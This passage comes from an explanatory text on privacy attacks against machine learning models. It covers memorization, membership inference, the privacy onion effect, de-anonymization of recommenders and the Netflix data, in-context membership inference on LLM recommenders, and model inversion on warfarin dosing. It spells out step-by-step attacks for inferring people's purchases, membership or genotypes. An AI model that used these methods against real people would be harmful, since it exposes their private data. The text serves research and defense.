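Researchers can't directly measure how often each subgroup appears in a real dataset, because the relevant subgroups depend on how a network represents images and may not match human categories. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory's predictions instead.

Computing the scores directly would take millions of training runs, because each of the 50,000 examples in CIFAR-100 would need its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and used the same networks to score every example. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks had trained on any given photograph, and 1,200 had not. The photograph's estimated score is the fraction of the first group that labeled it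 correctly minus the fraction of the second group that did.

Memorization was common, with about 32% of ImageNet's training images scoring at least 0.3. Some were mislabeled or unrecognizable, and others were correctly labeled but atypical. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without any of the high-scoring images, accuracy on new images fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random.

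That difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. A fair objection is that the most heavily memorized third of ImageNet added only 3.4 points of accuracy. However, a random third also contains many memorized images, and the theory predicts that many memorized images are useless. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar comparison on text classifiers, where removing the most memorized examples also hurt performance more than removing random ones.

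Better evidence that memorizing a lone example helps with the rest of its subgroup comes from pairs of images in which training on one greatly improves accuracy on the other. Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for memorized training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images were paired with only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop on the whole test set.

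Some of this is an artifact of how people assembled the datasets. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. Memorizing a photograph helps a network a lot if the test set contains nearly the same one. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

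### Storing details that don't matter

Fitting a label is a mild form of memorization. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate model has to store almost everything about some of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In an invented case of the kind they study, each patient's record has 1,000 yes/no fields. A rare disease fixes 100 of these fields, and the other 900 are random. If the training set contains only one patient with the disease, the training program cannot identify which 100 fields matter. The next patient with the disease will match that record on about 550 fields, all 100 that the disease fixes and about half of the rest, while an unrelated patient will match on about 500. These totals vary by chance by only about 16, so a classifier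 that keeps the whole record can usually distinguish the two patients. If it keeps only 100 fields chosen at random, the totals fall to about 55 and 50 and vary by about 5, so it will often be wrong. It therefore has to keep the 900 irrelevant fields as well. With several patients with the disease, the program could start discarding the fields on which their records differ.

Brown and colleagues prove that for such tasks, any training method with near-optimal accuracy, however well designed, must produce a model that holds a sizeable fraction of all the information in the training set. The proof assumes that the subgroups are independent of one another, which they admit is a big simplification for real images or text. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could extract the information in a reasonable time, though they did extract lone examples from simple classifiers trained on artificial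 data.

### Is memorization really necessary?

A 2017 experiment by Devansh Arpit and colleagues seems to contradict the long-tail argument. They showed that some techniques against overfitting make a network worse at fitting random labels but hardly affect its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but classified at most 78% of new images correctly, so they were still memorizing a great deal. With the only two techniques that left a noticeable share of the real training labels unfitted, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new images. Feldman's reply seems right to the extent that a network can lose the ability to memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels and still memorize the few thousand that matter.

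*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score partly measures generalization, because a photograph scores high only if the network cannot work out its label from the other photographs. The paper instead adds an extra output to the network and trains it to predict a random label for each image, which only memorization can achieve. Success on this task does not correlate with Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100, and the paper takes this as support for the view that less memorization and better generalization are not directly linked.

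The lack of correlation shows that "memorization" refers to at least two different things. It does not refute the long-tail theorem, which is about true labels on lone examples. Feldman's score also has a direct meaning for privacy, since it equals the advantage of an attacker who sees only the label.

Other recent work extends the theory. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds that memorization is necessary for certain problems whose data has many yes/no fields when only one training example is relevant. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorization is necessary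 apply to typical datasets.

The theorems prove that memorization is necessary for some distributions, and the experiments show that it helps on a few image and text collections, but neither shows that a hospital's classifier has to memorize its patients. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a counterexample. Its digits vary little, each class has thousands of examples, and Feldman and Zhang found only 35 strong pairs in it.

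### Who is exposed

Even in MNIST, a few images are unlike the rest. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked classifiers whose accuracy on training data and on new data differed by less than one percentage point. They targeted only records with few "neighbors", meaning other records that produce similar outputs, and found them using reference models trained on their own data. This step does not involve the target model, so an attacker can choose victims in advance.

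The method picked 16 of 20,000 digits. Long and colleagues tested each one against 100 classifiers, half of which had trained on it. The attack detected a digit in 74% of the classifiers that had trained on it, and 93% of its detections were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results on personal data were much weaker. For 13 people in a census dataset, the attack made 34 of 650 possible correct identifications, along with 12 false ones. For five patients in a breast cancer dataset, it made eight of 250, along with one false one. These results show that a well-generalized model can leak, but the numbers are too small to estimate precisely how often patients are at risk.

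Long and colleagues also found that exposure can change while the gap stays the same. When they trained the digit classifiers ten times as long, accuracy on new digits rose from 96% to 98% and the gap stayed at about one point, but the attack recognized its chosen digits in 74% of cases, up from 6%. A standard technique against overfitting reduced the number of vulnerable digits from 52 to one. The attack still sometimes succeeded on that digit, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often.

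A record can also affect a classifier's answers about other records. Long and colleagues chose one person in the census data whom they could not identify at their strictest setting by querying that person's own record. When they queried 15 artificial records instead, they identified the person in 14% of the classifiers trained on the person's record, with no false positives.

A hospital's classifier would probably expose patients with rare conditions, unusual anatomy or uncommon combinations of traits. Disclosure is often worst for these patients, because few others could be mistaken for them. If Maria's scan shows an ordinary case of pneumonia, she is less exposed because hundreds of other scans look similar.

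### The privacy onion

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested an obvious remedy, deleting the most exposed records. They ran LiRA on every CIFAR-10 training image, removed the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000, and retrained.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA had originally identified 1.5% of members, but only 0.1% among the 45,000 images that remained after the removal. One would expect the rate for those images to stay at 0.1%, but it rose to 0.6%. Removing the other images had exposed some that were previously safe.

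Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for why removing the most exposed images leaves other images more exposed. Measurement noise was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference. They also tested whether the removal had freed capacity that the network then used to memorize other images. Adding 5,000 randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100 should have taken up any spare capacity, but the remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed about as exposed as without them.

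The remaining explanation is that similar unusual images lower one another's memorization scores. If the training set has two photographs of trucks upside down in ditches, each helps the network label the other, so neither has a very high score. Deleting one raises the other's score. Consistent with this, Carlini and colleagues found that a few nearby images accounted for most of the effect. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing all 5,000 raised the attack's average advantage from 42 to 80 points. Removing 25 well-chosen images for each one produced more than half of that increase. The same procedure added only 8 points for randomly chosen images.

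This matters for the right to have one's data erased. If a patient with a rare disease asks a hospital to delete their record and retrain its classifier, the hospital may expose another patient with the same disease. An attacker could even choose which records to have deleted in order to expose a particular person. If the hospital runs a privacy test and concludes that Maria is safe, that result is valid only for the exact dataset it tested.

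### Estimating each person's risk from one model

Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 networks to measure the exposure of each image, which would be impractical for a hospital. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) estimates this exposure from a single trained model.

They start with linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a drug dose, as a weighted sum of a patient's features. Under standard assumptions, the amount by which including a patient in the training data lowers the loss on that patient is, to a close approximation,

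expected gap ≈ 2ε²h / (n − p)

where n is the number of patients and p the number of features. The leverage h measures how unusual the patient's features are, and ε is the difference between the patient's actual dose and the dose that the true relationship would predict. A patient with four times the typical leverage and twice the typical error has a gap 16 times as large. Unusual features alone are not enough to expose someone whose dose is exactly what one would expect. The gap also shrinks as the dataset grows.

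The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply a version of the formula to that layer alone. To test it, they trained 200 shadow models per task and used LiRA to find the 1% of records that were most exposed. They checked how many of these records were in the top 5% by their score. A random ranking would put 5% of them there.

| Task and model | Found by ranking on loss | Found by the new score |
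|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, large pretrained network | 74% | 90% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized network | 24% | 37% |
| Sentiment of sentences, language model fully retrained | 28% | 29% |
| Sentiment of sentences, only the last layer trained | 11% | 8% |

Computing the score is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. It is a little surprising that the score works, because Feldman and Zhang had found that hardly any memorization happens in the last layer. When they retrained only that layer on CIFAR-100, 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Perhaps the last layer is enough to show which records are unusual, even though earlier layers memorize them.

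A hospital could use the score as a first check. But it missed more than a third of the most exposed images on CIFAR-10 and nearly two-thirds on CIFAR-100, so a low score is weak evidence that a patient is safe. Dorseuil and colleagues advise against simply deleting the records it flags, because of the onion effect. They suggest using the score to decide which records need stronger protection during training.

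## How can a recommendation list reveal what one customer did?

Each purchase slightly changes a shop's lists of related items, so someone who watches those lists from day to day can sometimes work out who bought what. This is possible even though the lists name no customers and lack the per-record confidence values through which a classifier leaks information.

### How a shop builds the list

Most online shops use item-to-item collaborative filtering, which relates products to one another through the customers they share. From its table of customers and purchases, the shop computes a similarity score for each pair of items. According to Calandrino and colleagues, Amazon's original published method used cosine similarity, which for purchases is

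similarity = (customers who bought both items) / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

If 100 customers bought a certain tent, 400 bought a certain sleeping bag and 50 bought both, the score is 50/√(100 × 400), or 0.25. Dividing by the square root keeps bestsellers from topping every list. The tent's page shows the items with the highest scores, and the shop updates the scores as new purchases come in.

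A system that relates items only by their descriptions, such as genre or author, can't leak purchases this way because it doesn't use anyone's purchases.

### Publishing the ratings themselves

The best-known privacy failure involving recommenders came from a published dataset, not from a model's outputs. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for an improvement to its film recommendations. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with numbers in place of the subscribers' names. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings and the dates probably couldn't find themselves in the data, because it had released only a small sample and perturbed it.

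*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker can find a subscriber's record by knowing a few films the subscriber rated, the ratings, and their rough dates. A program scores every record by how well it fits this knowledge, giving more weight to films that few people rated. It accepts the highest-scoring record only if that score beats the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates off by up to two weeks, the attacker could single out 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

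Sampling gave little protection because the program usually detected when the right record was missing. The perturbation was negligible. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances in the data. Netflix had altered at most one of the 306 ratings in one record and at most five of the 229 in the other.

To show where an attacker might get the necessary knowledge, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. For two of these users, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. For nearly all the others, the lead was no more than two standard deviations. The two large leads are hard to explain by chance, but nobody confirmed the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users an attacker could identify.

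In 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, this time with demographic data about its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission objected that outsiders might re-identify those customers. Mithal (2010), an official at the commission, wrote in a letter closing the inquiry that Netflix had suspended the plan and would give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) attributed the decision to a lawsuit under a federal law that forbids video rental firms from disclosing customers' film preferences.

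In their retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the idea behind the attack to the 1950s or earlier. The idea is that a few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none does so alone. But the attacker needs a record to match those facts against, and Netflix had published one for each subscriber. A shop that publishes only related-items lists gives outsiders no such records.

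### Watching the lists change

Calandrino and colleagues got around this by comparing the lists over time. Their attack has four steps.

1. Find out some of the target's purchases. People review products under their own names, post about what they are reading and list favorite books on social networks.
2. Save the related-items list of each known item at regular intervals.
3. Compare each new set of lists with the previous one, and note which other items have appeared or moved up.
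4. For each of those items, count the lists in which it rose. If the count passes a threshold, infer that the target has just acquired it.

Suppose the insurer knows from Maria's public reviews that she owns a beekeeping guide, a history of Portuguese tiles and a manual on repairing harmoniums. On Tuesday she buys a book about living with HIV, which 64 other customers already own. The table shows how her purchase changes the similarity between that book and each of the three books the insurer knows she owns. The last row adds a famous novel that she also owns.

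| Maria's book | Owners | Owners who also have the HIV book | Similarity to the HIV book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping guide | 40 | 1, then 2 | 0.020, then 0.039 |
| History of tiles | 30 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0.023 |
| Harmonium manual | 25 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0.025 |
| Famous novel | 40,000 | 30, then 31 | 0.0188, then 0.0192 |

The HIV book climbs in one list and enters two others on the same day. Hardly anyone else owns all three obscure books, so a purchase by Maria is the most likely explanation. But a book can also rise in all three lists by chance. If an unrelated book has a 1% chance of rising in any one of these lists on a given day, and the lists move independently, its chance of rising in all three is one in a million. A catalogue of 100,000 books would then produce a false alarm about once every ten days, so a careful attacker would want to know more than three of her books.

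The novel is almost useless to the insurer because Maria's purchase raised the similarity by only 2.5%, and any of 40,000 people could have caused the change. Obscure items leak more because each buyer is a larger share of the total. An obscure item also tends to appear near the bottom of other items' lists, where scores are low and one customer can change the order.

The known items should also be largely unrelated to one another. Nearly everyone who rents the second season of a television series has rented the first, so a film that rises in both seasons' lists provides little more evidence than a film that rises in one. Customers with unrelated interests are therefore easier to identify.

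The lists alone don't show which item the customer bought last. If Maria had owned the HIV book for years and bought the beekeeping guide on Tuesday, the similarity between those two books would have changed in the same way. Amazon's public sales ranks can help identify the latest purchase, because an item usually jumps in rank just after someone buys it, especially if it rarely sells.

### What the attack recovered

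On Hunch, the attacker tracked the covariances between users' answers to multiple-choice questions about themselves. When tuned for accuracy, the attack inferred a third of the test users' secret answers and made no mistakes. The only real users in the test were five volunteers, each with 15 answers the attacker knew and five secret ones. The method also assumes the attacker can get the target to answer a chosen set of questions at a known time.

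The LibraryThing test was closer to passive observation. It followed three very active users for four months, and the attacker knew 200 of each user's books. At one setting the attack made 58 inferences per user, and half were right. At a stricter setting it made six per user, and 90% were right. These users added 30 to 40 books a month, so the stricter setting found only about five of the 120 to 160 books each had added. Many wrong inferences came from public libraries, whose accounts list thousands of books and may include every book the attacker knows the target has.

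The music service Last.fm was harder to attack because it published only one update during the experiment, after about four months, and that update combined each listener's activity with that of millions of others. For one of the nine users tested, the attack produced 2,612 inferences, of which 557 were correct. At its strictest setting, it produced ten, of which seven were correct.

For a larger test, Calandrino and colleagues built their own recommender and ran it on the Netflix Prize data, counting each rating as a transaction. They sampled 10,000 subscribers, gave the attacker half of each person's transactions, and targeted the roughly 1,570 people for whom the attacker had at least 100. Over one month, the attack recovered 4.5% of these people's transactions (about 68 of 1,510) at 90% accuracy, or 7.5% at 80% accuracy.

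The researchers kept the sample small because the attack would have worked poorly on the full dataset. With 460,000 subscribers and only 17,770 films, dozens of people may rate the same pair of popular films in one day. In their tests on real sites, customers of large sites were also generally safer than customers of small ones.

The evidence from Amazon is the weakest. Over a month, the attack made 290,182 inferences about more than 500 active reviewers, but only 787 of these had support from at least five lists. Amazon doesn't publish individual purchases, so Calandrino and colleagues could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. They describe three such cases. In one, a gay-themed film entered the lists of five items that a man had reviewed, and he reviewed the film within a month. Three cases are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and this check misses purchases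 that customers keep private by not reviewing them.

The attack appears to do more than guess what a person would probably buy. On simulated Hunch users, it got 74% of the secret answers right, while a statistical predictor using the same published figures got 34%. That comparison was unfair to the predictor, because each simulated user picked answers at random in proportion to their popularity, so one answer gave no clue to another. The Netflix simulation is more convincing because it used real behavior. At least half of the films that the attack correctly inferred were outside the top 1,000 that a predictor would have suggested for that person. The attack also fails if the target's purchases are not in the shop's data, whereas an ordinary prediction doesn't need them to be there.

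An attacker who can open accounts has a quicker method against recommenders that find the k customers most similar to a user and suggest what those customers bought. The attacker opens k fake accounts and fills each with items that Maria is known to own. Each fake account's k nearest neighbors are the other fakes and Maria, so any recommended item that the fakes don't already have must be one she bought. About eight known items are enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of customers. The attacker must also know the algorithm and k. Calandrino and colleagues included this attack for completeness.

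### Was this customer in the training data?

Later work applied membership inference to recommenders and tried to determine whether a recommender was trained on a given person's history. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) present their attack as the first of this kind in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*.

The attacker knows Maria's history and sees which items the recommender suggests to her, but not their scores. (Shops usually show personal suggestions only to the customer, so this is already privileged access.) Using a separate set of ratings, the attacker computes a vector for each item, a list of numbers that summarizes which kinds of people like it. The attacker then takes the difference between the average vector of the items in Maria's history and the average vector of the items suggested to her. If the recommender trained on her history, its suggestions should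 resemble that history and the difference should be small. A small neural network, trained on the output of a shadow recommender, uses the difference to predict whether the recommender trained on Maria's history.

Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested three kinds of recommender: item-to-item filtering, a latent factor model (which describes users and items by a few hidden traits), and a neural network. These are the results when the attacker knew the type of recommender and had similar data.

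| Dataset | Item-to-item | Latent factor | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon digital music | 0.926 | 0.775 | 0.987 |
| Last.fm | 0.939 | 0.777 | 0.916 |
| MovieLens films | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.998 |

Much of this success comes from the set-up. The recommender gave members personal suggestions and gave every non-member the most popular items, so the attack mostly had to tell a personal list from a generic one. As a defense, Zhang and colleagues drew each non-member's suggestions at random from a larger pool of popular items, without changing how the recommender treated members. The attack's AUC then fell to between 0.50 and 0.51 for the latent factor model on all three datasets, and from 0.987 to 0.576 for the neural recommender on Amazon music. Only the item-to-item recommender remained clearly exposed on that dataset, at 0.812.

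The attack also depended on good substitute data. When the attacker trained the shadow recommender on a different dataset, the AUC was below 0.6 in 45 of 54 combinations, although Zhang and colleagues call their results strong in most cases even in this setting. Short lists weakened the attack too. Cutting the list from 100 suggestions to 20 lowered the AUC for the item-to-item recommender on MovieLens from 0.998 to 0.764.

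### Similar users and popular items

A recommender that never trained on Maria's history may still suggest things she likes, because it trained on people with similar tastes or because nearly everyone likes those things. So if her suggestions resemble her history, that alone is weak evidence that her history was in the training data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic difficulty for the field.

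*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) corrects for popularity in a simple way. The attacker opens an empty account to see what the site recommends to a user with no history. If Maria's recommendations are closer to her own history than to this generic list, the attacker counts her as a member. The attack needs no shadow model, and the paper reports high accuracy at a low false-positive rate on five recommenders. But the method still assumes that non-members receive generic recommendations. As the survey by He and colleagues points out, many recent systems base recommendations on a person's latest clicks, so they also personalize them for people who were not in the training data.

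ME-MIA, an attack designed for those systems, sends many queries and trains a copy that ranks items in the same order as the target. The attacker can then use the copy's scores in place of the real system's hidden ones. Another attack, DL-MIA, tries to separate features that would appear in any recommender from those specific to the attacker's shadow recommender. It also gives less weight to users whose features it estimates poorly.

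The most direct way to infer a customer's purchase is RecLiRA, which applies the likelihood-ratio method to recommenders. Similar users and popular items raise the confidence in a purchase whether or not the shadow recommenders trained on it, so they don't by themselves make the purchase look like part of the training data. The attacker needs the target recommender's confidence scores, but most sites show only a ranking, so RecLiRA is better suited to a company checking its own system.

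RecLiRA can test whether a single purchase was in the training data, as well as whether a customer was. This matters because having bought a particular drug reveals more about someone than being a customer of the pharmacy that sold it. A real purchase that the company left out of training would count as a non-member.

### Guessing traits from a person's own ratings

In 2012, Udi Weinsberg and colleagues showed that a recommender could infer users' gender from their ratings alone, after learning from other users who had stated their gender. In their retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov mention similar inferences of pregnancy from shopping records and of psychological traits from Facebook likes.

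This can be an unwelcome intrusion, but it is not leakage of training data. Suppose that a film service trains a gender predictor on 10,000 other people and then applies it to Maria's ratings. The guess combines her own ratings, which the service already has, with a general pattern in who likes which films. It would be much the same if the service had left any one of the 10,000 people out. Adding Maria to the training data would usually make little difference either. Anyone who had her ratings could train a similar predictor on different people and never touch the service's model. (Whether a guess of this kind should count as a privacy violation is a separate dispute.)

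The Netflix case involved both kinds of inference. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched an IMDb user to a record in the Netflix dataset, which disclosed ratings he had not made public. They then guessed his politics from his ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky, which would have worked equally well if he had posted those ratings himself.

### Private histories in the prompt

Some newer recommenders use a general language model without training it on the shop's customer data. Instead, the shop writes a prompt that contains instructions, a few examples of other customers' histories with the items recommended to them, and the current customer's history. The model imitates the examples without any change to its parameters, but the prompt contains other customers' private records.

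He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular person was among the examples a shop put in the language model's prompt. Each prompt contained examples from one to ten people. The attacker already knew the target's history and some earlier recommendations.

In the simplest attack, the attacker asks the model whether it has seen a user with Maria's history. This worked surprisingly well, but it almost stopped working when the researchers added an instruction not to answer such questions. Two other attacks look like ordinary requests. In the first, the attacker submits Maria's history, asks for ten recommendations and counts how many match the ones she received before. The model tends to repeat those recommendations if her example is in the prompt, so the attacker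 infers that it is there when enough of them match. Cut-offs of about six to ten matches worked best. In the second, the attacker replaces part of her history with very different items. A model with her example in its prompt tends to repeat the old recommendations, while a model without it adapts more to the altered history.

Both attacks worked on small and large open models, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS, with data about films, books and beauty products. Telling the model to vary its recommendations weakened the attacks in some cases, as did having a second model check the output for similarity to the examples, but neither defense was reliable. The tests by He and colleagues each used 100 members and 100 non-members, which is too few to measure false-positive rates below 1%. The researchers also chose the examples at random, whereas a real shop might choose customers who resemble the current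 one. An attacker who submitted Maria's history could then cause the shop to put her record in the prompt.

The models might instead have memorized these well-known datasets during their original training. To check, He and colleagues showed three of the models all but the last item in a user's history and asked for the missing one. The best of the three recalled it for 0.22% of users in the film data, and none showed measurable recall of the book or beauty data. The leak therefore came almost entirely from the prompt. A shop could stop it for a given customer by leaving that customer out of future prompts, without retraining the model.

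## When a model helps guess a sensitive trait, has it leaked anything?

Guessing a person's gender or politics from film ratings relies only on general patterns. Medicine is a harder case, because doctors want models to find these patterns. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin also helps an outsider guess a patient's genes. Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a privacy leak or just a consequence of knowing how warfarin works.

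### Working backwards from a dose

Doctors prescribe warfarin widely to prevent strokes. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Doctors usually started everybody on the same dose and adjusted it over many clinic visits. To improve on this, researchers had published more than 50 papers by early 2013 on predicting the dose from a patient's genes, body and medical history.

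Fredrikson and colleagues studied one of these formulas, a linear regression from an international consortium. They fitted it to 2,644 of the consortium's patients and kept another 853 for testing. The consortium had already released these records without names, so the researchers used them in place of similar datasets that hospitals keep private.

Suppose Maria takes warfarin, and her insurer knows her stable dose because it pays for her prescriptions. The insurer also knows her age, height, weight and race. It wants to know her VKORC1 genotype, which can be G/G, A/G or A/A. The attack has four steps.

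1. List every possible patient record that agrees with what the insurer knows about Maria, filling in the unknown fields, including the genotype, with every value they could have.
2. Run each record through the formula to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight. The weight is higher if Maria's real dose is close to the prediction, judged by the formula's typical error, and if the filled-in values are common in the population.
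4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

The insurer needs only the formula, its error and the population frequencies, and researchers commonly publish all three. If the genotype is the only unknown field, the calculation reduces to

weight = (share of the population with the genotype) × (fit between the real and predicted dose)

In the invented example below, Maria takes 20 mg a week and the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 10 mg. A perfect prediction has a fit of 1.

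| Genotype | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 40 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 30 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 37% |
| A/A | 30% | 20 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 54% |

The insurer would choose A/A, with a 54% chance of being right.

On the real patients, the attack guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A regression trained directly to predict the genotype was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a regression trained to predict it did better than always guessing the most common genotype, which three-quarters of patients have.

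These figures are for patients in the training data. On the 853 other patients, the attack was three points less accurate for VKORC1 (the paper's introduction gives the difference as four). The difference was real, since it persisted on average when Fredrikson and colleagues split the patients in 100 other ways. But about 19 of the 22 points by which the attack beat the simple guess didn't depend on whose records were in the training data, so they would also have applied to people who had never taken part in the research.

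The simple guess is also a weak baseline because it ignores everything the insurer knows about Maria, including her race. VKORC1 variants are much more common in some ancestries than in others, so someone who knew her race and had a table of those frequencies could probably do better than 36% without the dosing formula.

### What it cost to stop the attack

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested two ways of making the formula differentially private. One adds random noise to the function that the regression minimizes. The other adds noise to a table of patient counts and fits the regression to that table.

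The noisy regression almost completely stopped the attack at ε = 1 or less. The attack was no more accurate on training patients than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat the simple guess by only five points. By ε = 20, the attack worked almost as well as with no protection. The noisy table leaked more than the noisy regression at every setting tested.

To find out how the noise would affect patients, they simulated a clinical trial based on the design of a real one, CoumaGen. They drew virtual patients from the 853 and tested three starting doses for each: the standard fixed dose, one from the ordinary formula and one from a private formula. Over 90 simulated days, a model of the body's response estimated how quickly each patient's blood would clot, and the program adjusted the dose at clinic visits as a doctor would. They then used published rates to convert the clotting times into risks of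 stroke, bleeding and death.

At ε = 5 or less, patients generally did worse with the private formulas than if everyone had received the same starting dose. In the worst case, the risk of death or another serious outcome was 1.26 times as high. At ε = 20, the private formulas began to help patients but gave little privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues tested nothing between 5 and 20, so there may be a tolerable compromise in that range.

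The insurer exploits the same link between genes and dose that the doctor needs, so noise that hides the link from the insurer also hides it from the doctor.

However, the figure of 1.26 comes from a simulation that used 2014 methods. Real trials had not yet confirmed that genetic dosing helps patients, so the benefit lost with the private formulas may never have existed. The same ε also requires less noise relative to the pattern when the dataset is larger, and 2,644 patients is a small dataset. When a model can't be both private and useful, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting who may use it. That seems sensible for a dosing formula, since the insurer doesn't need it.

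### A correlation that holds for everyone

Shokri and colleagues objected to counting such inferences as breaches. Suppose a model reveals a strong link between a visible physical feature and a genetic disease. Anyone who knows about the link can then look at a stranger and infer something about their genome, even though the stranger may never have heard of the study and the people who ran it may not know the stranger exists. Shokri and colleagues call this "spooky action at a distance". The model's creator could not have prevented this inference by choosing different participants or another training method, because any model that makes accurate predictions on new people has to contain the link.

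For comparison, *The Privacy of Secured Computations*, a talk by Smith (2015), describes a university department that publishes its average salary before and after a professor resigns. If the average was $100,000 for 20 professors and is $98,000 for the remaining 19, the one who left earned $138,000. Here the published figures reveal one person's salary, and they could not have done so if that salary had been left out of the first average.

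Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made this difference the test of a privacy violation. In a 2016 blog post, he argued that learning facts about a population is just science, and distinguished personal information from private information. In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer quote him as defining private information as "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data". Maria's genotype is not private by this definition, because the insurer's guess would have been practically the same if she had refused to take part in the warfarin research.

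McSherry's test is much weaker than an older standard. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. Most people would probably want privacy to mean this. But Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard.

Dalenius's standard is hard to meet because of what an attacker may already know. Suppose the insurer has heard Maria say that she takes exactly half the average dose of warfarin. If a study then reports that the average is 30 mg a week, the insurer can work out that Maria takes 15 mg. It could not have done so without the study, so the study violates the standard, even if Maria was not in it. Any finding that is new to somebody can violate the standard in this way when combined with the right background knowledge.

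Dwork proposed differential privacy as a replacement, since it limits only the extra risk that comes from taking part.

In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities advised that anonymized data should resist "inference", meaning that nobody should be able to deduce one attribute of a person from others with significant probability. Acs and colleagues reply that people use data precisely to make such deductions, so a dataset that strictly met this standard would be worthless. They propose a test closer to McSherry's, in which an auditor predicts a person's trait from the released data, removes that person's record from the original data, anonymizes the rest again, and repeats the prediction. If the two predictions are similar, the inference comes from the rest of the group.

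Graham Cormode made the strongest reply to this in 2011, arguing that a better guess about someone is a privacy risk whether or not that person's data helped produce it. He also showed that a classifier could satisfy differential privacy and still predict people's sensitive traits accurately. If an insurer correctly guesses Maria's genotype and raises her premium, she is harmed even if the insurer could have done the same to someone whose data was never used.

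Acs and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that some inferences about groups can be harmful, and want an ethics committee to review data releases even when the data is properly anonymized. They also want the group to be large. A statistic about a city is clearly acceptable, but one about the residents of a single building may not be, because a claim about six households is nearly a claim about each of them.

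The two sides are partly answering different questions. Maria can use McSherry's test to judge whether she would be safer keeping her data out of a study. Cormode's argument bears on whether the hospital should publish the resulting model, which can harm her even if joining the study did not. That harm alone can't be enough reason to withhold a model, or it would rule out publishing most medical research, including the finding that VKORC1 affects the dose of warfarin a patient needs. The hospital should weigh the harm against what doctors and patients gain.

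### Counting only what members lose

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, adopted a measure that leaves population-wide patterns out. An attacker's attribute advantage is

P(correct guess | person in the training data) − P(correct guess | person not in it)

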